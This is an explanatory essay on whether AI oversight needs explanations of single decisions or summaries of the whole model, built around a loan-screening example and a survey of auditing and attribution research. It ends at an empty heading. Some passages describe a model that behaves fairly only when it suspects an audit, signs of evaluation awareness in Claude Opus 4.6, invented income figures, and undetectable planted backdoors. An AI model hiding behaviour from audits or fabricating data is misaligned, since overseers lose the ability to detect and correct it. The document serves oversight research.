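# Explanations of single decisions or summaries of the whole model: what AI oversight needs

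## The two kinds of explanation and the tasks they serve

An explanation of an AI system describes why the system behaves as it does, in a form that a person or another program can use. Researchers in explainable AI sort explanations by how much behaviour they cover. A per-decision explanation, which the research literature calls a local explanation, accounts for one output or action. A global summary, or global explanation, describes how a model behaves, or what it represents internally, across many inputs. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the reasons for rejecting one bank loan application as an example of a local explanation, and describe global explanations as giving the patterns present in general.

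People who oversee AI systems have to choose between explanations of single decisions and summaries of the whole model, or put resources into both. They are trying to catch misalignment, meaning behaviour or reasons for behaviour that differ from what the people responsible for a system want. Anyone who knows how a model produced an output can see some misalignment from that output alone, but some appears only over thousands of outputs that are each unremarkable.

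A bank might use a language model to screen loan applications. The model reads an applicant's income, debts, credit history and personal statement, writes a few sentences of reasoning and recommends approval or rejection. A loan officer signs off on each recommendation, and a risk team is responsible for the model as a whole. Researchers have run experiments on several models roughly like this one.

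*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) puts the distinction in mathematical form. Let $f$ be the model and $T$ a simpler stand-in for it, such as a short list of rules. $T$ explains $f$ on a region of inputs if its outputs stay close to those of $f$ there and its complexity is low. For a global explanation, the region is the whole set of inputs that matter for the task. For a local explanation, it is a ball around one input $x^*$:

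$$B_r(x^*) = \{x \in X \mid d(x, x^*) \le r\}$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two inputs, and $r$ sets how far the explanation reaches. Under this definition, local and global explanations differ in degree. Widening $r$ makes a local explanation more global, and a simple $T$ will usually fit worse as the region grows. The definition requires only that $T$ match the outputs of $f$. A rule list can do that even if $f$ computes those outputs differently, so a good fit does not guarantee that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what produced the output.

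### What each form would show the bank

Feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to one output. Some methods alter parts of the input and record how the output changes, while others compute the model's sensitivity to small changes in each part. In a typical result from *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (2022), one loan applicant's income and age did the most to raise the probability of approval, and having four children lowered it. A loan officer would learn from these scores that family size counted against this applicant, but not whether it counts against others.

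Stated reasoning is the explanation that the model itself writes. For an AI agent, it forms part of a trace, the record of the steps, tool calls and stated reasons in one run. It is easy to obtain and read, but it can leave out factors that affected the decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 two copies of a loan application that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one copy on the stated grounds that the debt-to-income ratio was too great a concern, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither answer mentioned religion, so a loan officer who saw only one of the copies would have had no reason to object.

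A description of one activation can reveal information that the model doesn't state in its output. An activation is a list of numbers that represents the state of the model's computation at one layer and one point in the text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in English and another to reconstruct the activation from that description alone, and rewarded close matches. The descriptions reveal user traits, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from context. For the loan model, a description taken just before the recommendation might mention that the applicant is probably a woman, even though the form had no question about gender.

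A description of a model's activations might also be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions can contain invented details, though these usually keep to the right theme. A close match between a description and an activation doesn't guarantee that the description is good. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related system by Chalnev whose descriptions identified the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple classifiers did better than the descriptions at sorting the same activations by content. *Activation Oracles* (2025) takes a more direct approach, in which an overseer asks a question in plain language and a specially trained model answers it from the activations.

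A feature dictionary is a global explanation. It is a learned list of directions in a model's activations, each labelled with what seems to activate it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that people add these labels afterwards, by inspection, whereas an activation description is in English from the start. The bank's risk team could search the list for entries about ethnicity or religion.

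Finding no race-related entry in a model's feature dictionaries is weak evidence that race cannot affect its decisions. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 12B matched pairs of mortgage applications, identical except for a typically Black or typically White name. They found no such entry, yet the model's activations differed between the two groups. Adding an amplified copy of that difference at certain middle layers turned nearly all of the 32 approved applications with White-associated names into rejections. They suggest that the information may be spread over many entries, or that the dictionaries were too small to isolate it.

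A behavioural profile consists of measured rates, or written descriptions, of what a model does over many test or real conversations. In the same experiment, approval rates over 1,500 pairs were 27.27% for White-associated names and 27.13% for Black-associated names, a gap well within chance. But a profile covers only what somebody chose to measure. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) describes a simulated credit-underwriting system in which signs of a prestigious education shifted the scores for applicants' qualifications while approvals differed little, so a table of approval rates would have hidden most of the effect.

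A policy summary is a short description of an agent's behaviour, or a small selection of examples, meant to convey the agent's overall strategy. It suits systems that act over many steps. If the bank let its model request documents, propose terms and chase late payments, the risk team might watch a dozen well-chosen episodes and learn that the model keeps asking self-employed applicants for more documents until they give up.

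### Looking inside the model is a separate choice

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) treats the scope of an explanation and the access it requires as separate axes. A model's stated reasoning and a description of its activations both explain one decision, but only the description requires access to the model's internals. A behavioural profile and a feature dictionary both cover many inputs, but only the dictionary requires that access.

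The confusion is understandable, because Dhar and colleagues' table of methods classes both families that examine internal mechanisms as global. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) instead describes such tools as extending both local and global explanation, and activation descriptions support this. The same global quantity can also be measured with either kind of access. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports average gender bias in credit scoring measured both by changing the gender given in the prompt and by keeping the prompt neutral while changing the model's internal state.

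If auditors do better with a feature dictionary than with transcripts of single conversations, the gain may come entirely from seeing inside the model rather than from the wider view.

### Forms in between

Some models can be converted into a form that provides both kinds of explanation. *An Interpretable Loan Credit Evaluation Method Based on Rule Representation Learner* (2023) presents a credit model that converts into sets of rules. A bank can read all the rules to understand the model, or trace a single refusal back through them to find the reasons for it. Large language models do not convert into readable rules in this way, so researchers have looked for other ways to connect the two kinds of explanation.

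One way to connect the two kinds of explanation is to state a single applicant's reason as a pattern. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), a rejected applicant learns that the model predicted default for all 594 other past applicants whose "average months in file" fell below 48. Another way is to pool many per-decision explanations, as *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) does for language models that judge other texts. Its method writes each judgement as a rule with "because" and "despite" clauses, joins the rules into a graph of concepts, and then combines and checks them. For the loan model, one such rule might be "rejected because of high debt, despite steady income". *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) cites research in which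 users may form a picture of a whole algorithm from a collection of single explanations without such a method. But if none of the pooled explanations mentions a factor such as religion, the summary will not mention it either, however many are pooled.

Comparing two models, which researchers call model diffing, also falls between the two kinds of explanation. When the bank updates its model, the risk team can run the same applications through both versions and look only at the decisions that changed, or it can compare the versions' internals. Either comparison gives the team far less to read than a full description of the new version, but it will not reveal a defect that both versions share.

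### Three oversight tasks

Which explanation is useful depends on what the overseer has to decide. A loan officer, for example, must accept or reject one output, perhaps within minutes. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that almost all the studies it examined included some per-decision explanation, because users need one for this choice, but differed on which to show. The main danger is overreliance, which means accepting a wrong AI output.

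The risk team must decide whether to release the model at all. It has more time, and it usually has a list of known concerns, such as unequal treatment by race, and needs rates for them that it can compare with a limit. Developers of general-purpose models face the same decision. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the company tests its Claude models before each release to see whether they will behave safely in the real world.

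Searching for an unknown defect is harder because there is no list of defects to check. Doshi-Velez and Kim explained that this search will always be necessary for complex systems, because nobody can list every scenario in which such a system may fail and designers will not have thought of every bias beforehand. Arcuschin and colleagues automated part of the search. A language model read 30 inputs from each task and proposed attributes that might influence the decision, which the researchers then tested on up to 2,500 inputs. Across hiring, lending and university admissions, they found effects that earlier manual work had not covered, including those of Spanish fluency and formal writing.

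An explanation of a single decision can also start a search for an unknown defect, provided that somebody has noticed a case worth explaining. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. Activation descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data in which prompts had been translated into English but their foreign-language replies had not.

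### Five kinds of misalignment

A one-off bad act is a single harmful or forbidden action with no wider pattern behind it. For example, the loan model invents an income figure for an applicant whose payslip is missing and approves the loan, and all the evidence is in that applicant's file.

A model can make an acceptable decision for a reason its overseers would reject. The two applications that differed only in religion are an example, if the debt ratio was borderline enough to justify either answer. One pair could be a fluke, but over 2,500 applications, Arcuschin and colleagues found that the model approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often, and that it cited religion in only 12.4% of responses where the decision flipped. They call any such systematic shift a "bias", without judging whether it is unfair.

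Other defects are visible only across many cases. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, gave several generations of language models a mortgage underwriting task built on real application data and varied the applicant's race. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, though any single denial might have had a plausible explanation.

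Behaviour that appears only under a condition is absent from most inputs, and therefore from most tests. Suppose that the loan model is unbiased except that it always approves files from one broker. A profile that excluded that broker would not show the bias, and averaging might hide it in a profile that included the broker. In real cases, a condition can also change the size of an effect, as with the racial disparities that Bowen and colleagues measured, which were larger for riskier loans. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) uses simulated applications that vary both race and credit score, which can show the credit scores at which a racial gap appears.

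The last kind is behaviour the model conceals. The loan model screens fairly whenever a batch of applications resembles an audit, and favours one group the rest of the time. This requires evaluation awareness, the recognition that someone is probably testing it. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of such awareness in activation descriptions where the model's own text contained none. A model can be aware of a test without concealing anything, and it can also leave something out without hiding it, as may be the case with the missing mention of religion. The kinds can overlap, since a model could conceal its treatment of the favoured broker.

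### Why people have favoured one or the other

The main arguments for explaining single decisions are that the people affected can contest them and that the people who must act on them can intervene in time. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), stresses contestability. An applicant who knows why the bank refused a loan can show that the data were wrong or the model faulty, and European law already imposes some duties to explain for this purpose. A bank officer needs the grounds for a money-laundering alert before reporting a customer to the police, and a supervisor with a stop button needs to know what the system is doing in time to press it. Single decisions may also be easier to explain than the whole model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) judges such explanations feasible even for complex models, which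 often can't be understood as a whole, but concedes that explaining one rejected loan does not provide an understanding of the entire system.

The main argument for global summaries is coverage. A risk team that reads 50 explanations has seen 50 applications out of perhaps 100,000, and someone had to choose which 50. A summary can draw on the whole set, including cases nobody thought to ask about, so it has a better chance of revealing unknown defects. Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesized that global explanation may matter when the goal is to detect bias, and local explanation when someone needs a justification for one decision.

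Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, reviewed some 40 years of work and found that little of it had compared the benefits of local and global explanations. They cited one comparison, by Alam in 2020, in which local justifications improved people's immediate satisfaction with decisions, while global explanations affected their final judgements of understanding. People who feel satisfied and well informed can still miss a defect.

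## What mathematics says about finding defects case by case

A reviewer who reads decisions one at a time can find a rare defect only if at least one defective case is in the pile. Suppose that a behaviour occurs on a fraction $p$ of inputs and that the reviewer draws $n$ cases at random. The chance that all of them miss the behaviour is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If the loan model invents an income figure in one of every 1,000 files, a reviewer who reads 1,000 random files has a 37% chance of seeing no invented figure. With 3,000 files, the chance is still 5%. Both percentages hold only if the reviewer recognises every invented figure on sight. A reviewer who recognises only half of them must read twice as many files to have the same chances.

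*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates that at this rate a 99% chance of detection takes 4,606 random queries. Choosing the queries cleverly may not reduce the number. The paper constructs models whose bad inputs are scattered so randomly that $m$ queries, however the auditor chooses them, find one with probability at most $mp$. Real defects are often easier to find. An auditor who suspects that the loan model favours one broker can check with a few queries that vary the broker's name, and investigator agents in auditing games rely on this kind of directed search.

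Sampling also requires test cases that resemble the ones the model will meet in use. Let a defect affect a fraction $\varepsilon$ of test inputs and a larger fraction $\delta$ of real ones, and let $L$ be the extra harm per affected input. Srivastava proves that after $m$ random tests, any method of estimating the real harm has an expected error of at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

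on either the defective model or a safe one. Suppose that the favoured broker supplies one test file in 10,000 but half of the files at one branch, that all of its files deserve rejection, and that the model makes no other mistakes. After 1,000 tests, the estimated rate of bad approvals at that branch can still be off by 11 percentage points or more on average.

A language model samples its words, so one safe output doesn't show that the same input will always produce safe outputs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this randomness to forecast failures that a test set is too small to reveal. Test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. For each test query, they measured the probability of an unwanted output, even if no such output had appeared. They then extrapolated from the ten highest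 probabilities to the worst query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that test and real queries come from the same source, and it needs near misses to extrapolate from, which a model that behaves perfectly until a trigger appears doesn't produce.

### Patterns that no single case shows

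A disparity between groups takes many cases to detect, even though it may affect far more people than an invented income figure does. Suppose that the loan model rejects 30% of applicants in one group and 25% in another, equally qualified group. The risk team wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap, and accepts a 5% chance of a false positive if there is none. The standard formula gives the number of cases it needs from each group:

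$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.25 \times 0.75]}{(0.30-0.25)^2} \approx 1{,}250$$

A reviewer who reads 50 files, 25 from each group, is very unlikely to detect the gap. In a sample that small, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 13 percentage points, more than twice the true gap.

Matched pairs greatly reduce the number needed. If the team submits each file twice, changing only the applicant's group, and the change turns 5% of files from approval to rejection and never the reverse, about 160 pairs give the same chance of detection. But this only works for a factor the team has already thought of.

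Faithful explanations could reduce the number further. If each of those extra rejections came with an explanation that named the applicant's group as the reason, a reviewer would have a 95% chance of finding at least one such explanation among 59 files from the disadvantaged group. The reviewer would need about 480 files if only 12.4% of those explanations mentioned the group, which is how often Claude Sonnet 4 mentioned religion in the relevant cases of the experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues. Per-decision explanations can therefore in principle reveal a pattern faster than statistics can, but how much faster depends on how often they are faithful.

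### Why an overall rate does not identify the bad case

The size of a defect across the whole model does not show which decisions to reverse. In the example above, the model rejects 300 of every 1,000 applicants in the disadvantaged group, but would have rejected 250 at the other group's rate. About 50 of the 300 may therefore have a grievance, but no one can identify them from the two rates alone.

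The same problem affects monitors, which are programs that check each action an AI system takes and raise an alarm if it looks bad. A monitor might detect 95% of bad actions and raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. If one action in 1,000 is bad, 100,000 actions include 100 bad ones. The monitor catches 95 of them and also flags 999 harmless actions, so only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%.

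An overseer who blocked every flagged act would be wrong about ten times out of eleven. The monitor is still useful, because it reduces the number of acts to examine from 100,000 to 1,094. Separating the 95 correct flags from the 999 false alarms requires information about each act, which a per-decision explanation or a full trace can supply.

The monitor does better at estimating how common bad acts are. Srivastava gives the relation between the fraction of acts flagged, $q$, and the fraction that are truly bad, $p$. If $\alpha_1$ is the detection rate and $1-\alpha_0$ the false alarm rate, then

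$$q = p(\alpha_0+\alpha_1-1) + (1-\alpha_0)$$

Here $q$ is 1.094%. Subtracting the 1% false alarm rate and dividing by 0.94 recovers the true rate of 0.1%. Over 100,000 acts, chance variation gives this estimate a 95% range of roughly 0.03% to 0.17%. But the estimate is sensitive to the assumed false alarm rate. If the real rate were 1.1% and the team believed it was 1%, its estimate of bad acts would double.

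### Checking explanations against other decisions

Someone who can't look inside a model can still check whether its explanations agree with its other decisions. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines two such checks. For example, a classifier might label a photograph "savannah" with the explanation that it contains a zebra. The explanation is consistent if every photograph that receives it also gets the label "savannah". It is sufficient if every photograph containing a zebra gets that label, including one whose own explanation mentions a baobab tree. Both checks need explanations that apply to more than one case. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if nearly every case gets its own explanation, nobody can verify faithfulness in this way.

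*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines how many cases an auditor needs when the provider of the explanations may be dishonest. The auditor might be a regulator or a group of rejected applicants who pool their letters. It receives a random sample of cases, with the model's decision and an explanation for each. It cannot choose the cases or inspect the model.

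As in the earlier definition of a local explanation, a simple rule $g_x$ stands in for the model $f$ within a region $R_x$ around the case $x$. For a rejected loan, the region might be all applicants with a debt ratio above 45% and less than two years in their job, and the rule might be "reject". The explanation is consistent with the model to the extent that the model does reject the other applicants in that region. Its local loss is the fraction of cases in the region on which rule and model disagree:

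$$L(E,f,x) = \Pr\left[g_x(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\right]$$

The auditor sets a limit $\gamma$ on acceptable local loss and estimates what fraction of explanations exceed it.

The size of the regions largely determines how much data is needed to check the explanations. Let $\lambda$ be the share of all cases that fall in the smallest region. If $\lambda$ is 1%, a sample of 1,000 applicants contains about ten from that region, and its explanation can be checked against them. If $\lambda$ is one in a million, the sample will almost certainly contain none, and the provider could have invented the explanation without being caught.

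Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove bounds in both directions. If $\epsilon$ is the error the auditor will tolerate, then for any auditor there are a model and a set of explanations on which it fails at least a third of the time, unless its sample is larger than about

$$\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\epsilon}}$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. An auditor might hope to get round this by pooling weak evidence from many regions, but the proof uses models for which a handful of cases in a region carries no information at all. In the other direction, they describe an auditor that succeeds with a sample of the order of

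$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\gamma^2\epsilon^2}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. It splits the sample in two and checks the explanations in one half against the decisions in the other. For small $\epsilon$, both bounds grow roughly as $1/\lambda$, so regions a tenth of the size need about ten times as many cases.

Finding defects case by case is harder when each case has many features, because the regions may then have to be tiny. A flat boundary can match a curved one only over a small patch. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in another. They prove that any explanation with a flat boundary for a point on the outer sphere either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where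 $d$ is the number of features. That limit is one case in 19,683 with ten features and less than one in a billion with 20.

The example is artificial, and when the data has few columns, explanations can cover regions large enough to check. The result also doesn't apply to attribution methods based on Shapley values, which don't define a region. Even so, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that for complex, high-dimensional models, outsiders who see only decisions and explanations cannot establish that the explanations are genuine. They see more access to the model as the only way forward. An auditor who can run the model on chosen cases can pick several inside the same region instead of waiting for them to turn up.

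### When the explanations are honest

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) reaches more encouraging results under more favourable assumptions. Its auditor chooses its own queries, knows the type of model, and receives truthful explanations. It has to decide whether changing one particular feature, such as sex, would by itself change some of the model's decisions. Without explanations, it can submit random pairs of cases that differ only in that feature. If the feature changes the decision in one pair out of 1,000, a 95% chance of detection takes about 3,000 pairs, the same as for any other behaviour that rare.

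For a linear model, a single query can replace all of those pairs. Such a model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and approves any applicant whose total passes a threshold. A counterfactual explanation describes the nearest imaginary applicant who would have received the opposite decision. That applicant differs from the real one in each feature in proportion to the feature's weight, so if the two have the same sex, sex has a weight of zero and never affects a decision. The auditor can draw this conclusion about the whole model from one decision because they already know that the same weights apply to every applicant.

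Other kinds of honest explanation help less reliably. An anchor is a range of feature values within which the decision stays the same. Yadav and colleagues show that an honest anchor can be so uninformative that it saves the auditor no queries. In their experiments on census income data, however, typical anchors cut the number of queries the auditor needed by more than half.

For decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of yes-or-no questions, the explanation is the path of questions that applied to the case. In the worst case, the number of queries an audit needs could be proportional to the number of nodes in the tree. On credit card default data, auditing a tree with 1,030 nodes for sensitivity to sex took 54 queries on average using these explanations, compared with 905 for random testing. The saving was smaller on forest cover data, where random testing was already fast,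 with 2 queries compared with 9.

These savings disappear if the auditor has to check that the explanations are true. If the provider uses a substitute model to answer every query, the auditor can't detect this by asking more queries. If the decisions are genuine but the anchors may be false, checking one anchor's accuracy to within a margin $\Delta$ takes a number of samples proportional to $1/\Delta^2$. Random testing for a sensitivity of size $\Delta$ takes a number proportional to $1/\Delta$. At 1%, checking the anchor takes about 18,000 samples, while random testing takes about 300 pairs. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend random testing when the provider is likely to lie.

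### Limits of feature attribution

Feature attributions can be uninformative even when a bank computes them with its own software and so does not have to worry about a lying provider. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examine what a person can infer from attributions about how the model would respond to a change in a feature. For example, a loan officer who reads that an applicant's credit score contributed positively will probably assume that a slightly higher score would have helped.

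Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. A method is complete if the scores for all features add up to the difference between the model's output on this case and its average output on a baseline $\mu$, such as the training data:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, have both properties.

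The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary around the case in question, and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule for reading the scores can guarantee a better trade-off between false positives and false negatives than random guessing. This holds for judging whether raising a feature would raise the output, and for judging whether the feature has any local effect.

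Suppose a model uses only credit score. It gives an applicant with a score of 700 a 60% chance of approval, and each extra ten points adds five percentage points. Completeness requires the attribution to equal 60% minus the average chance for the baseline applicants. If that average is 30%, the attribution is +30 percentage points. If it is 60%, the attribution is zero, and if it is 80%, the attribution is −20. A slightly higher score has the same effect in all three cases, and the attribution changes only because the model treats other, distant applicants differently.

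The theorem is about guarantees across a whole class of models, so attributions may still work on a particular one. They do work if the user knows that the model is linear. A plain gradient also correctly measures the effect of a very small change. But Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on the image datasets.

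Their alternative is to change the feature and run the model again. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to tell whether a model is sensitive to a group of ten features, with no false positives and a detection rate above 90%, provided the model's output cannot change too abruptly. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features in the group.

Correlated features also cause problems for attribution. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution fails even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If income and monthly spending rise together, two equally good versions of the loan model may rely on different ones, changing the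 ranking when the bank retrains. Its remedy is to combine attributions across several models and accept that some features have no definite order.

### The cost of explanations with guarantees

Some explanations come with a proof, and for these we can compare how much computation it takes to explain one decision and to explain the whole model. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) study sufficient sets, which are sets of features that settle the decision once their values are fixed, whatever values the other features take. A local sufficient set does this for one applicant, and a global one does it for every possible applicant.

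For a linear model, finding the smallest sufficient set of features is easy for one decision and hard for the whole model. Bassan and colleagues prove the reverse for decision trees and neural networks. A single decision can have exponentially many minimal sufficient sets, while the model as a whole has exactly one. Overseers can use that global set to check whether a feature such as religion affects decisions. If the feature is outside the set, it can never change any applicant's decision. If it is inside, changing it alone would flip the decision for at least one applicant. For neural networks, however, even the easier global problem has no known algorithm that is efficient in every case.

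Both kinds of explanation also have a mathematical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can in some settings plant behaviour that no efficient inspection will detect, even one with full access to the model. This limit does not apply to everything an attacker might plant. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a defender with full access and enough labelled examples can reconstruct behaviour planted only through training labels.

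### Which assumptions fail for language models

Most of these theorems are about classifiers that always give the same output for the same input. Language models usually don't, and this affects the guarantees behind attribution. SHAP uses the Shapley value, which scores a feature by adding it to every subset of the other features and averaging the change in output. The scores are complete, meaning that they sum to the total change in output, because the output for each intermediate subset is added once and subtracted once. If the model samples a new answer each time, the two no longer cancel. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that storing the first answer for each subset and reusing it restores completeness, although another run might store different answers and produce different scores. Exact scores also require an output for every subset, and a loan file with 20 sentences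 has more than a million. The faster approximations examined in the paper lose some of the guarantees.

An attribution score also needs a numerical output. For the loan model this could be the probability of the word "reject", but a paragraph of reasoning has no such natural number. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) reports finding no well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended text. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't directly apply either, because it concerns features that can take many values, whereas a word in a prompt is often just present or absent. Attribution scores for a language model therefore have neither the original guarantees nor a direct proof that they are uninformative.

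The assumptions behind *XAudit* fail more clearly. A language model is not a linear model or a small tree, so one counterfactual reveals little about its behaviour on other inputs. The model's stated reasons may also be false, as happened with the two loan applications that differed only in religion.

The setting of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg fits a rejected applicant quite well, because a reason written in English has no exact region, and few applicants submit similar personal statements, so there may be no other decision to compare it with. It fits the bank's own risk team much less well, because they can run the model as often as they like. To test whether a rejection depended on the stated debt ratio, the team can write 100 variants of the file with different ratios and run each one 20 times to allow for random variation. That takes 2,000 runs for one explanation, which may be reasonable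 for a disputed loan, but a portfolio of 100,000 loans would take 200 million runs.

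## Experiments in which people review single decisions

A loan officer with a few minutes for each file cannot run 2,000 variants of it through the model to check the model's stated reason. The officer reads the recommendation and the explanation, then accepts or rejects the recommendation. The explanation helps oversight if it makes the officer more likely to reject a wrong recommendation.

Many experiments mainly report how often people reach the right answer with the AI's help, which is not the same thing. Suppose that the AI is right in a fraction $a$ of cases, and that a person accepts a fraction $r$ of its right answers and a fraction $w$ of its wrong ones. If there are only two possible answers, the person's accuracy is

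$$a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

An explanation might make people five percentage points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. If the AI is right 95% of the time, their accuracy would rise by 4.5 points, but they would also accept more wrong answers, which raises the rate of overreliance, $w$. An experiment can therefore find that explanations improve decisions even though they weakened oversight.

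### Per-decision explanations compared with global ones

Mueller and colleagues found little work that compared the two kinds of explanation. There have been two direct comparisons since, and both have problems.

In a 2022 online experiment, 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice that appeared to come from an AI tool. Radiologists had actually prepared the advice and the explanations, and the advice was right in six cases and wrong in two. One group saw a per-decision explanation, a box around the part of the image that supported the diagnosis. The other group saw what the researchers called a global explanation, a typical X-ray of the suggested condition with a note that the tool had found the patient's image similar to it.

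When the advice was right, physicians who saw the boxes made the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw typical images. When the advice was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time with the boxes and 26.1% with typical images, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians received wrong advice in only 429 decisions, so a rough 95% range for the effect of the boxes is from 11 percentage points worse to 6 points better.

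The physicians who saw boxes also spent about four seconds less on the advice, and moved towards it faster even when it was wrong. They didn't report more confidence in their diagnoses or rate the advice as more useful, so a questionnaire would not have shown the effect. The experiment had no group without AI advice, so nobody knows how many of the wrong diagnoses the advice caused.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed two of their earlier experiments. In one, 146 online participants judged loan applications, and in the other, 96 screened job candidates. Everyone saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and one explanation, which was either a feature attribution or a "model-centric" explanation meant to convey the model's general logic.

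When the AI was right, the odds of a correct decision were 1.46 times higher with feature attributions, based on 1,066 decisions. The regression coefficients imply that accuracy rose from about 49% to 59% when the AI expressed low confidence, and from 73% to 81% when it expressed high confidence. The AI's confidence had a larger effect (odds ratio 2.83) than the type of explanation.

To study overreliance, Cau and Spano looked at cases in which the AI was wrong and expressed low confidence. The effect of feature attributions depended on "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. The attributions made people with low scores less likely to copy the wrong answer, but made people with high scores more likely to copy it. Cau and Spano suggest that concrete reasons discourage blind copying, but that people who like to think may use the same reasons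 to convince themselves that the AI is right.

This finding is fragile. It rests on 133 decisions, or about 33 for each combination of explanation and thinking style. The difference between the two groups of people only just reaches statistical significance ($p = 0.041$), and the reduction among people with low scores does not reach it ($p = 0.10$). The percentages in the article's text are also far from those that its regression table implies:

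| Need for cognition | Explanation | Copied the wrong answer, in the text | Copied the wrong answer, implied by the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Model-centric | 28% | 81% |
| Low | Feature attribution | 11% | 62% |
| High | Model-centric | 17% | 67% |
| High | Feature attribution | 24% | 80% |

Both columns show the same reversal, but at very different levels. The baseline in the regression is the hiring task, so the gap might come from a term for the loan task that the table leaves out. The number of decisions is also puzzling, because each loan participant should have seen two cases in which the AI was wrong and unsure, which makes 292 decisions from the loan task alone. The table's caption mentions the "tails" of the thinking-style scale, so the analysis may have dropped people with middling scores. Cau and Spano report no separate result for cases in which the AI was wrong and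 confident, which would probably be the hardest errors for an overseer to catch.

A more basic problem is that the loan task compared two per-decision explanations, because its model-centric explanation was an anchor, which normally explains a single decision. Only the 96 people who screened job candidates could have seen a description of the whole model. The X-ray experiment has a milder version of this problem. A typical image of pneumonia helps to explain why the tool suggested pneumonia for a particular patient, but it does not describe how the tool behaves across many patients.

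The two experiments give fairly good evidence that pointing to features of the case makes people more likely to accept correct advice. They don't show which kind of explanation helps people reject wrong advice. Neither experiment tested anything like a real global summary. For a loan officer, that might be a note that the model is wrong about 40% of self-employed applicants, so the officer would know when to be suspicious.

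### Explanations compared with none

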